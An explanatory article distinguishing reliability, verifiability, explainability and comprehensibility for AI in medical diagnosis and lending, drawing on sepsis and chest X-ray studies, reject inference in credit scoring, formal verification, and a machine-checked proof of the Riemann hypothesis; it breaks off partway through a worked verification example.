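# Reliability, verifiability, explainability and comprehensibility as separate requirements for AI in medical diagnosis and credit decisions

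## What do reliable, verifiable, explainable and comprehensible mean?

Reliability, verifiability, explainability and comprehensibility are four properties that a doctor, a lender, a regulator or a member of the public may demand of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. They matter most for high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses and credit decisions, which can seriously affect a person's health, money, rights or opportunities. People often group the four under one word, such as "transparency" or "trustworthiness". Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, name lack of transparency as one of the main barriers to AI in clinics, since clinicians should be confident that they can trust a system. But that confidence could rest on a long record of correct diagnoses, on an outside audit, or on reasons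 that the clinician can read and judge, and a system may offer any one of these without the others.

### Two systems and some vocabulary

Two invented but typical systems serve as examples. A chest-scan reader takes a patient's chest X-ray and returns a probability that the patient has pneumonia. A loan scorer takes a loan application and returns a score for how likely the applicant is to repay.

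Each system uses a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. Each input is called a feature. The loan scorer might use a few dozen features, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. For the chest-scan reader, every pixel's brightness is a feature, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than a million. The function also contains adjustable numbers. In machine learning, a computer program sets these numbers using a training set, a collection of past cases with known answers, such as old scans with the radiologists' findings or old loans with their repayment records. It adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs on these cases are close to the known answers. This procedure doesn't ensure that the model relies on the same features as a doctor or banker would.

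An interpretable model is one simple enough in form for a trained person to follow directly. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points, adds one point for each full 1,000 dollars of yearly income, subtracts 30 points for each payment missed in the past two years, and lends to anyone with 520 or more. An applicant who earns 45,000 dollars and missed one payment gets 500 + 45 − 30 = 515 points, so the lender refuses. The reason is easy to see, as is the fact that without the missed payment the total would have been 545 and the lender would have agreed.

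The chest-scan reader is far more likely to be a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. An engineer could print out all those numbers and still not know why a particular scan came out at 83%. A model whose workings are hidden or too complex for a person to follow is called a black-box model. Secrecy and complexity need different solutions. If the lender keeps its simple points score secret, the score is a black box to applicants, and publishing it solves the problem. Publishing the neural network would help very little, because its calculations would still be too complex to follow.

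### The four properties

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct outputs under the conditions in which people use it. A tester can measure the chest-scan reader's reliability by comparing its outputs with the patients' true conditions, without examining how the model works. The conditions of use matter because a reader that does well at the hospital that supplied its training data may do worse at another hospital with different machines and sicker patients.

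Verifiability is whether people can establish, independently of the system, that a claim about it or one of its outputs is true. This depends on what evidence is available to them, such as test records, access to the model, or a mathematical proof. A loan scorer can be highly reliable, but if its owner lets nobody see the repayment records, outsiders have only the owner's word for its reliability.

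A system is explainable if true reasons can be given for its outputs. A reason is true if it describes what led the model to its output. Suppose a loan scorer marks an applicant down for her postcode, not her income. "Your postcode lowered your score" is then a true reason, even if a postcode is a terrible ground for refusing a loan, and an explanation that cited her income would be false. How accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output is usually called faithfulness, though some authors, including Markus and colleagues, call it fidelity.

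Comprehensibility is whether a given group of people can understand and use the information they receive. A table of statistical weights may be clear to the analyst who built a loan-scoring system but useless to the applicant, so a claim that a system is comprehensible is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Comprehensibility can still be measured, and the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues have proposed a definition based on how well people perform after studying what a machine has learned.

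The table gives cases in which one property is present and another missing. All but the last are made up.

| Present | Missing | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Verifiability | A loan scorer predicts repayment well, but the lender keeps every record that could establish it. |
| Verifiability | Reliability | Auditors with full access to a chest-scan reader's results establish that it misses a third of pneumonias. |
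| Reliability | Explainability | A chest-scan reader is right in hospital after hospital, and nobody can find out what in the images drives its outputs. |
| Explainability | Reliability | The lender's points score yields its exact reasons every time, and predicts repayment badly. |
| Explainability | Comprehensibility | An applicant receives a complete and accurate list of the 2,000 weights behind her refusal. |
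| Comprehensibility | Explainability | A refusal letter gives low income as the reason, in plain words, when missed payments drove the score. |
| Verifiability | Comprehensibility | Computers certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any person could have read it. |

### Two uses of "verify"

People use the word "verify" in two senses. One is to establish a claim about a model as a whole. For example, a trial on several thousand scans could support the claim that the chest-scan reader finds at least nine in ten pneumonias at a certain hospital. A short proof, with no trial, is enough to show that extra income never lowers an applicant's total in the points score, because income only adds points, whatever the other features are.

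The other task is to check a single output. A radiologist who looks at a flagged scan again, or orders a more detailed one, verifies the output for that patient but learns very little about the model in general.

Showing that a system is reliable overall does not verify any single output, nor does the reverse hold. If the chest-scan reader is right on 95% of 10,000 scans, it is wrong on 500, but the percentage does not identify which ones. Verifying single outputs is also much easier in some fields than in others. A radiologist can re-examine a scan today, but a loan officer has to wait to find out whether an applicant will repay over the next five years. If the officer refuses the loan, there will never be a repayment record.

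People sometimes use explanations to verify a model. Markus and colleagues list this among the main reasons for wanting explanations, and cite interviews in which clinicians asked to see which features a model had used so that they could spot inappropriate ones. They also note that an explanation may reveal a fault but cannot guarantee that a model is fair or robust, and that these properties do not require explainability. They add that once a model has been shown to perform well enough, the drawbacks of explaining it may outweigh the benefits. This is close to the position that proven reliability is enough, although they broadly favor explanation.

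### An unsettled vocabulary

None of these words has an agreed definition. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) examined how their use varies across research fields. It searched conference papers from 2007 to 2016 in computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science for words built on "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", and recorded which other words appeared nearby. Cognitive scientists used the terms far more often, and near words like "participant" and "task". In neural-network papers the nearby words concerned methods and algorithms, and in language-processing papers they concerned features and examples. Doran and colleagues acknowledge that the search was shallow, but it is enough to show that "explainable" was used differently in different fields.

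They responded with their own definitions. An opaque system is one whose mechanism the user cannot see, either because a company keeps it secret or because inspecting it gives no insight. An interpretable system is one whose mathematics the user can see, study and understand. A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output, and the user can work out from them how the input relates to the output. By these definitions, a comprehensible system can also be opaque. For example, a chest-scan reader that prints "cloudy patch, lower left lung" beside its 83% would be comprehensible even if nobody knew how it had reached either.

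Doran and colleagues use a physician to illustrate the difference between comprehensible and interpretable systems. The physician is like a comprehensible system when mentioning a few high-level signs from the tests to a patient, and like an interpretable one among colleagues, where the physician can explain the technical route from symptoms to diagnosis. They suggest that a simplified account, built on a patient's incomplete and perhaps inaccurate preconceptions, may sometimes be desirable. They also warn against leaving users to assemble the explanation, because two analysts with different backgrounds may assemble different explanations from the same symbols. They would therefore reserve "truly explainable" for systems that do the reasoning themselves and produce a complete line of argument.

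Markus and colleagues considered this scheme three years later but did not adopt it. In their survey, an explainable system needs an explanation that has both interpretability and fidelity. Interpretability consists of clarity (the explanation gives a single rationale, and a similar one for similar cases) and parsimony (it is compact). Fidelity consists of completeness (the explanation holds enough information to compute the output from the input) and soundness (it is truthful to the model). They do not define comprehensibility separately because they treat it as the same thing as interpretability. They also see no practical need to assess separately whether the mechanism is visible, because explanations of a hidden mechanism will be less accurate, and fidelity already covers that.

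The two schemes can classify the same system differently. Suppose the words "cloudy patch, lower left lung" come from a separate caption-writing program and have nothing to do with what produced the 83%. The system is still comprehensible by Doran and colleagues' definition, but it is not explainable by Markus and colleagues' definition, because the caption is clear and compact but unfaithful. The survey also records a computer science usage in which a system is interpretable if someone can formally prove that the relation between its input and output is correct, which is much closer to verifiability. Official standards bodies also have their own definitions.

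From here on, "explainability" refers only to whether the reasons given are true of the model, roughly what Markus and colleagues call fidelity, and "comprehensibility" refers only to whether particular people can follow them. "Interpretable" describes a model with a simple form. The main reason to separate explainability from comprehensibility is that they require different tests. Testing whether a reason is true of a model requires experiments on the model, while testing whether applicants understand it requires experiments on applicants, and a good result in one does not predict a good result in the other. Clarity and parsimony do not show whether a person understands an explanation, since a one-line formula is equally compact for a statistician and for an applicant who cannot read it. Markus and colleagues accept that an explanation's usefulness depends on the user's expertise, but their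 definition does not mention the user.

Separating explainability from comprehensibility departs from ordinary speech, in which an explanation that nobody can follow is hardly an explanation. Anyone used to that sense will find it odd to call a list of 2,000 weights any kind of success. But using one term for both would obscure the question of whether the same reasons can be both fully true and possible to follow. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that for sufficiently advanced systems they sometimes cannot be both.

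### The Riemann proof

There was an extreme case of verification without comprehension in mathematics in 2026. It involved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) gives general readers a rough version of the conjecture, which is that the primes never stray too far from the pattern mathematicians expect of them on average. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system, Claude.

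He released it as code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, with no accompanying paper in ordinary mathematical prose. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a page on his University of Waterloo site, reports that this proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading one line every second, day and night, would take about 197 days.

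The certificate came the next day, although mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, as Yates points out. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers and organizations who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. They based this on four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post published nine days earlier.

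The first criterion is that the formal statement must mean what people think it means. Xena gives a counterexample, two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two lines state something false. Lean still accepts them as a well-formed statement, and noticing the mistake takes a person who knows the intended theorem. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted it.

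Machines can check the other criteria. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Several proof checkers then checked the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel (the core program that checks each logical step) and others that third parties had written in different programming languages. Using different checkers matters because Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

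All of this evidence is open to others, as verifiability requires. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) posted a public table of results from MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, including checks still running. By that evening, one independently written checker had accepted the full exported proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein ran his own checks, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and published the scripts so anyone can repeat them.

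The checkers verified one proof by Claude. Their result doesn't measure how often Claude's proofs are right, and nobody needs to know that to accept this one. The same holds for AI mathematics from other companies. OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October, and Xena reports that three of those without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean code doesn't verify a paper's main theorem if it proves something else. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with code, around 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI did not say that it would.

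The files contained every logical step, but mathematicians were still far from understanding the proof. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that no human has read all 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page draft of a guide intended to be readable and in the style of classical number theory. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions in classical terms and proves none of them outright.

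On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a far shorter proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a "readable" edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein's checks of the compact edition all passed a day later. Reading the compact edition at one line a second would take about 21 hours, so a person would at least have time to read it. The edition meant to be readable is nearly four times as long, which is a problem for any definition that equates being easy to follow with being short.

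Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much the delay in understanding matters. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share and understand a proof and, above all, gain insight from it, and that the AI proofs have done none of this. Hales thinks mathematics matters for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) tells students that understanding is the goal, greets the proof with "Amazing!", and expects understanding to follow as mathematicians work through it. This has a precedent, since human experts had already unpacked an AI proof from only a month before, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

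The certificate was possible because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, which experts could agree on before the machines started. "This patient has pneumonia" has no formal statement that a proof checker could compare with an X-ray, and neither does "this applicant will repay". The evidence for most claims about the chest-scan reader and the loan scorer has to come from counting how often these systems are right.

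## How is reliability tested?

Measuring how often a system is right takes more than one number because it can make two kinds of error. The chest-scan reader, for example, can miss a pneumonia or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity, which computer scientists often call recall, is the share of ill patients that the system flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. A single accuracy percentage can hide either kind of error. If one patient in 100 is ill, a reader that never flags anybody is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

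A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called the positive predictive value or precision, depends on how common the illness is as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a diagnostic AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10 of 1,000 patients are ill. It flags 9 of those 10 and also 99 of the 990 who are well, so only 9 of its 108 positive results, about 8%, are right. If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, so about 69% of its positive results are right.

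*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from English hospitals. An AI system and the hospital's own report disagreed about some finding on 28,261 X-rays. The AI flagged 458 of these for a collapsed lung, but only 11 showed one, even though the specificity was 98%.

A lending model can appear to get worse just because fewer borrowers default. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit model built on loans from 2007 to 2016. When the model flagged a borrower as likely to default, it was right 35% of the time for 2017 and 26% of the time for 2018. The published figures imply that about 23% of the 2017 borrowers and 16% of the 2018 borrowers defaulted. At those rates, the model's sensitivity and specificity barely changed, and its flags were right less often because there were fewer defaulters to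 find.

Most models produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

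AUC measures only whether the scores are in the right order. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Of all patients to whom the reader gives an 83% probability of pneumonia, about 83 in 100 should have it. Halving every probability would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. A lender that sets interest rates by the predicted chance of default therefore needs calibrated predictions. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, built classifiers on MedCLIP, a medical image model, and found that all were overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated, despite AUCs from 0.84 to 0.91.

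### How many cases are enough?

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make errors later. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so a test with no errors puts the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. For example, 300 cases without an error support a claim that the error rate is under 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 cases only about 5% of the time. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026), a test of text classifiers, uses a slightly stricter formula. One classifier wrongly rejected none of 109 valid requests, which still left an upper limit of about 3.4% on its rate of wrong rejections.

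Test cases have to be independent, so ten scans of one patient do not count as ten cases. They also have to resemble the cases the system will meet, and the error being measured has to be possible in them. If 1% of patients are ill, a test on 300 patients includes about three ill ones, far too few to estimate how often the system misses disease. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would take 300 ill patients with no misses, and so about 30,000 patients in all. Even then the claim is statistical, unlike a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range.

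### Held-out data and shortcuts

Researchers test medical AI in a rough sequence, from old data to live use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a typical sequence: internal validation, external validation, silent running, an early study with clinicians, a randomized trial, and surveillance for as long as the system is in use.

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data, which are cases the developers set aside before training. The developers have to split the data by patient, as Pedersen and colleagues did, or the same person's data may appear in both training and testing. Testing on held-out data can reveal that a model has merely memorized its training cases. But the held-out cases come from the same hospitals and machines as the training cases, so they have the same peculiarities.

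The best-known example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models from the same kind of data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore separate the two groups by any difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

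The models did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to an output. These maps often highlighted the side markers. To check whether the markers affected the output, they swapped them between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, while swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Shifting the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. Simpler models and models trained on X-rays from a single region of Spain failed in the same way.

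This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has no medical connection to it. Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that relies on recognizing a patient's sex from the X-ray could score well at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanations should be required before clinical use, but people who think proven reliability is enough would disagree. The saliency maps suggested where to look for shortcuts, but the stronger evidence came from the swapping experiment, which measured only outputs.

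DeGrave later told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent. A later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retested published models on data from several hospitals and contradicted many of the original AUCs above 0.90.

Newer and larger models have shortcuts too. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then tested four existing models on the edited images. Two of the four were foundation models (large general-purpose models trained on broad data). In every model, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others, as if any sign of illness counted toward every diagnosis. Some of these changes may have been justified, because the generator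 often enlarged the heart as a side effect. Adding edited X-rays to the training data partly corrected the shortcuts, and AUC rose by 3–19% in internal tests and by 1–11% for five of six diseases in external ones.

Chest drains are another common shortcut. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray usually means somebody has already diagnosed it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without, so it was much weaker on the patients who still needed a diagnosis. In their own tests of MedCLIP, the gap was far smaller, 0.84 against 0.81. They are cautious about this result because they checked five images labelled as having no drain and found drains in three.

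### External validation

External validation means testing a model on data from people or places that were not used to build it. A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why hospitals need such testing. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

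Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. About 12% of the alerts were correct. The model caught only 183 patients whom clinicians had not already treated in good time. This is perhaps the most important result, because an alert adds little once the patient is on antibiotics.

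Much of the gap between Epic's and the University of Michigan's results for the sepsis model came from different definitions of success, although the case is often cited as a model failing when it moved to a new hospital. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by picking up signs that doctors are already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

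The results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version across external validations, and 0.47 is worse than guessing.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get an alarm that was much more or less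 sensitive. At one site the study also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients fell ill within an hour of arriving, before they had the blood count the model needs. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Silent running and randomized trials

In silent running, or shadow mode, the system processes data from real patients in real time, but clinicians do not see its outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital service that started this way so that staff could measure performance without risk to care. Silent running can reveal problems absent from tidy research datasets, such as unusable scans and results that arrive too late. There is no agreed way to do it, and a review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in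 methods and measures, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

None of this shows whether patients do better when clinicians use the system, so researchers also run randomized trials, which assign people to AI-supported or standard care by chance. The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women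 with AI and 1.76 without.

That difference could be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it did so narrowly, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had fewer mammograms to read with AI. This is strong evidence for AI and radiologists working together in this way, but it does not show how the AI would perform alone.

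An AI system can also work as intended without improving outcomes for patients. The LungIMPACT trial by Woznitza and colleagues tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Five English hospital trusts used this function on randomly chosen days between July 2023 and December 2024, and the analysis covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 lung cancers. With the function on, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a more detailed CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the function on and 46 with it off, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. Staff could see the AI's findings on all days, so the trial tested only the reordering of the queue, not AI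 assistance in general.

Null results like this are in the minority. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reports positive main results in 70 of 86 trials. Failed trials may be less likely to be published, so the true share of positive results could be lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

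### Monitoring for drift

A trial result applies to one version of a system under the conditions of the trial. New scanners, a different mix of patients or a software update can later change the system's performance, which is called drift. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model that gives each examination a score of up to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Although this is an improvement, a clinic that sends every top-scoring examination to a second radiologist would need to recheck its workload and thresholds.

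Monitoring is harder when a system influences the data used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small, but they say the general problem has no standard solution. Running the model without showing clinicians its alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals already depended on alerts for patient care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on deployment, found many proposals for monitoring but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

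### The loans that lenders never made

The Swedish trial could count missed cancers because they are usually discovered later. Lenders cannot count wrongly refused loans in the same way, because they see repayment only for the applicants they approved. This problem is known as selective labels.

Repayment outcomes can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. The default rate among borrowers was 16%. Had every applicant received a loan, the rate could have been anywhere from 2% (if every rejected applicant would have repaid) to 89% (if none would have). Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment records alone cannot narrow the range. Any accuracy figure for a loan scorer has the same limitation if it is calculated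 only from approved loans.

Lenders respond with reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a careful version. A simple statistical model trained on approved loans scores the rejected applicants. The procedure then labels only those with the highest and lowest scores, as likely defaulters or likely repayers, and adds more defaulters than repayers to the training data. The lender trains its final scorecard on the enlarged data, using a different type of model to reduce the risk that the scorecard will amplify its own bias.

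The estimates still come from people the lender approved and rest on the assumption that rejected applicants with similar records would behave similarly. A loan officer may have refused them for a reason missing from the data. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study in which Crook and Banasik tested this kind of assumption and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000; 169 of those borrowers defaulted. It concludes that the data lack the information the correction would need. It also cites recent work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with such methods raised accuracy while recall collapsed. This can happen because defaults are uncommon. Among LendingClub's borrowers, for example, a model that predicted no defaults would be 84%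 accurate.

Some evidence on the other side comes from payment fraud, where blocked transactions create a similar gap. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), a system that used inferred outcomes caught 12.3 percentage points more fraud than an older model, compared with a gain of 15.0 points when it used the true outcomes. Inference can therefore provide much of the benefit when the blocked cases closely resemble cases with known outcomes, but the results do not show what would have happened with any particular blocked transaction.

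Some checks supply no new evidence. *AI-BAAM* (2025) applied a scorecard built on approved Malaysian businesses to 264 rejected applicants and took the results as grounds for confidence in using it on new groups, although nobody knew whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The scorecard's agreement with the earlier refusals may mean only that it repeats the same mistakes. A lender can test this directly by lending to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and seeing who repays, but it must bear the cost of the extra defaults.

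### What researchers have to disclose

Readers can judge a test only if they know how the researchers ran it. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, notes that researchers studying diagnostic AI often don't report how they chose the threshold, how they handled missing data, the results for subgroups or where the data came from. Medical researchers have written reporting guidelines to close these gaps, each for a different kind of study.

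| Guideline | Kind of study | What it asks researchers to report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | Data sources, participants, predictors, performance and fairness |
| STARD-AI | Measuring diagnostic accuracy | Origin of the data, how people labeled and prepared them, external evaluation and fairness |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use by clinicians | Safety and human factors, such as how clinicians use or override the system |
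| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trial | Version of the algorithm, handling of inputs, interaction between people and AI, and analysis of errors |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated an older guideline, which Wong and colleagues had followed in their sepsis study, to cover machine learning. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for trials, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. STARD-AI, published in 2025, builds on a 2015 checklist whose items already included a table of the system's results against the true diagnoses. Such a table showed that 11 of the 458 alarms for collapsed lungs were correct, which readers could not have calculated from the 98% specificity alone.

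Unlike some cross-industry technical standards, the guidelines set no minimum performance, so a study of a useless model can comply with every item. They are also not binding by themselves. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* points out that STARD-AI's effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it, and that its length may deter some of them.

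## What can be proved about a model?

A test only covers the cases in it. If a model makes no errors on three hundred loan applications, that supports a claim about its error rate, but doesn't rule out that the next applicant would have scored better by earning less. Because a trained model is a fixed function, mathematics can sometimes settle whether this could happen to any possible applicant. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model meets a specification for every input in a stated range. The specification is an exact statement of what the model must or must not do.

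An engineer first writes the specification as a formula, such as "the output stays above zero". She then bounds the inputs, for example by limiting yearly income to between 0 and 1 million dollars. A program called a verifier computes which outputs the model could produce within those bounds. If all of them satisfy the specification, the verifier has a proof. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification. Anyone with access to the model can confirm a counterexample by running the model on that input. The verifier may also run out of time and return no answer.

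### Three specifications

Local robustness is about one particular input, such as one patient's scan. Write *f*(*x*) for the diagnosis that the chest-scan reader gives for a scan *x*. The reader is robust at a scan *x*₀ if

for every *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel *i*, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀).

A model is robust for a given image if changing the brightness of any combination of pixels by at most ε each never changes the diagnosis. Researchers often set ε to 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale and too small to notice. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 also deals with this kind of robustness. The specification can cover only inputs close to a given one. *FairQuant* (2024) points out that extending it to every possible input would require the same output for everybody, which would make the model useless. A proof for one patient therefore doesn't carry over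 to the next, and someone has to run the verifier again.

Monotonicity can cover all applicants. Write *s*(*x*) for the credit score of an application *x*. The score is monotonic in income if

for all *x* and *x*′ that differ only in income, income(*x*′) ≥ income(*x*) implies *s*(*x*′) ≥ *s*(*x*).

So higher income never lowers the score, other things equal.

For individual fairness, split an application into a protected attribute *a*, such as sex, and everything else, *x*. The model is individually fair if

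for all *x*, *a* and *a*′, *f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′).

A narrow definition of fairness requires that changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision. A lender that leaves sex out of the inputs satisfies this automatically, even if an applicant's sex can be predicted from her other features. *CertiFair* (2022) uses a broader definition, which requires the same decision for every pair of similar applicants, but someone then has to define "similar".

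### A worked example

Suppose a tiny network approves a loan when its output *y* is positive. It has two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, and it computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The specification is that *y* is positive for all inputs in these ranges.

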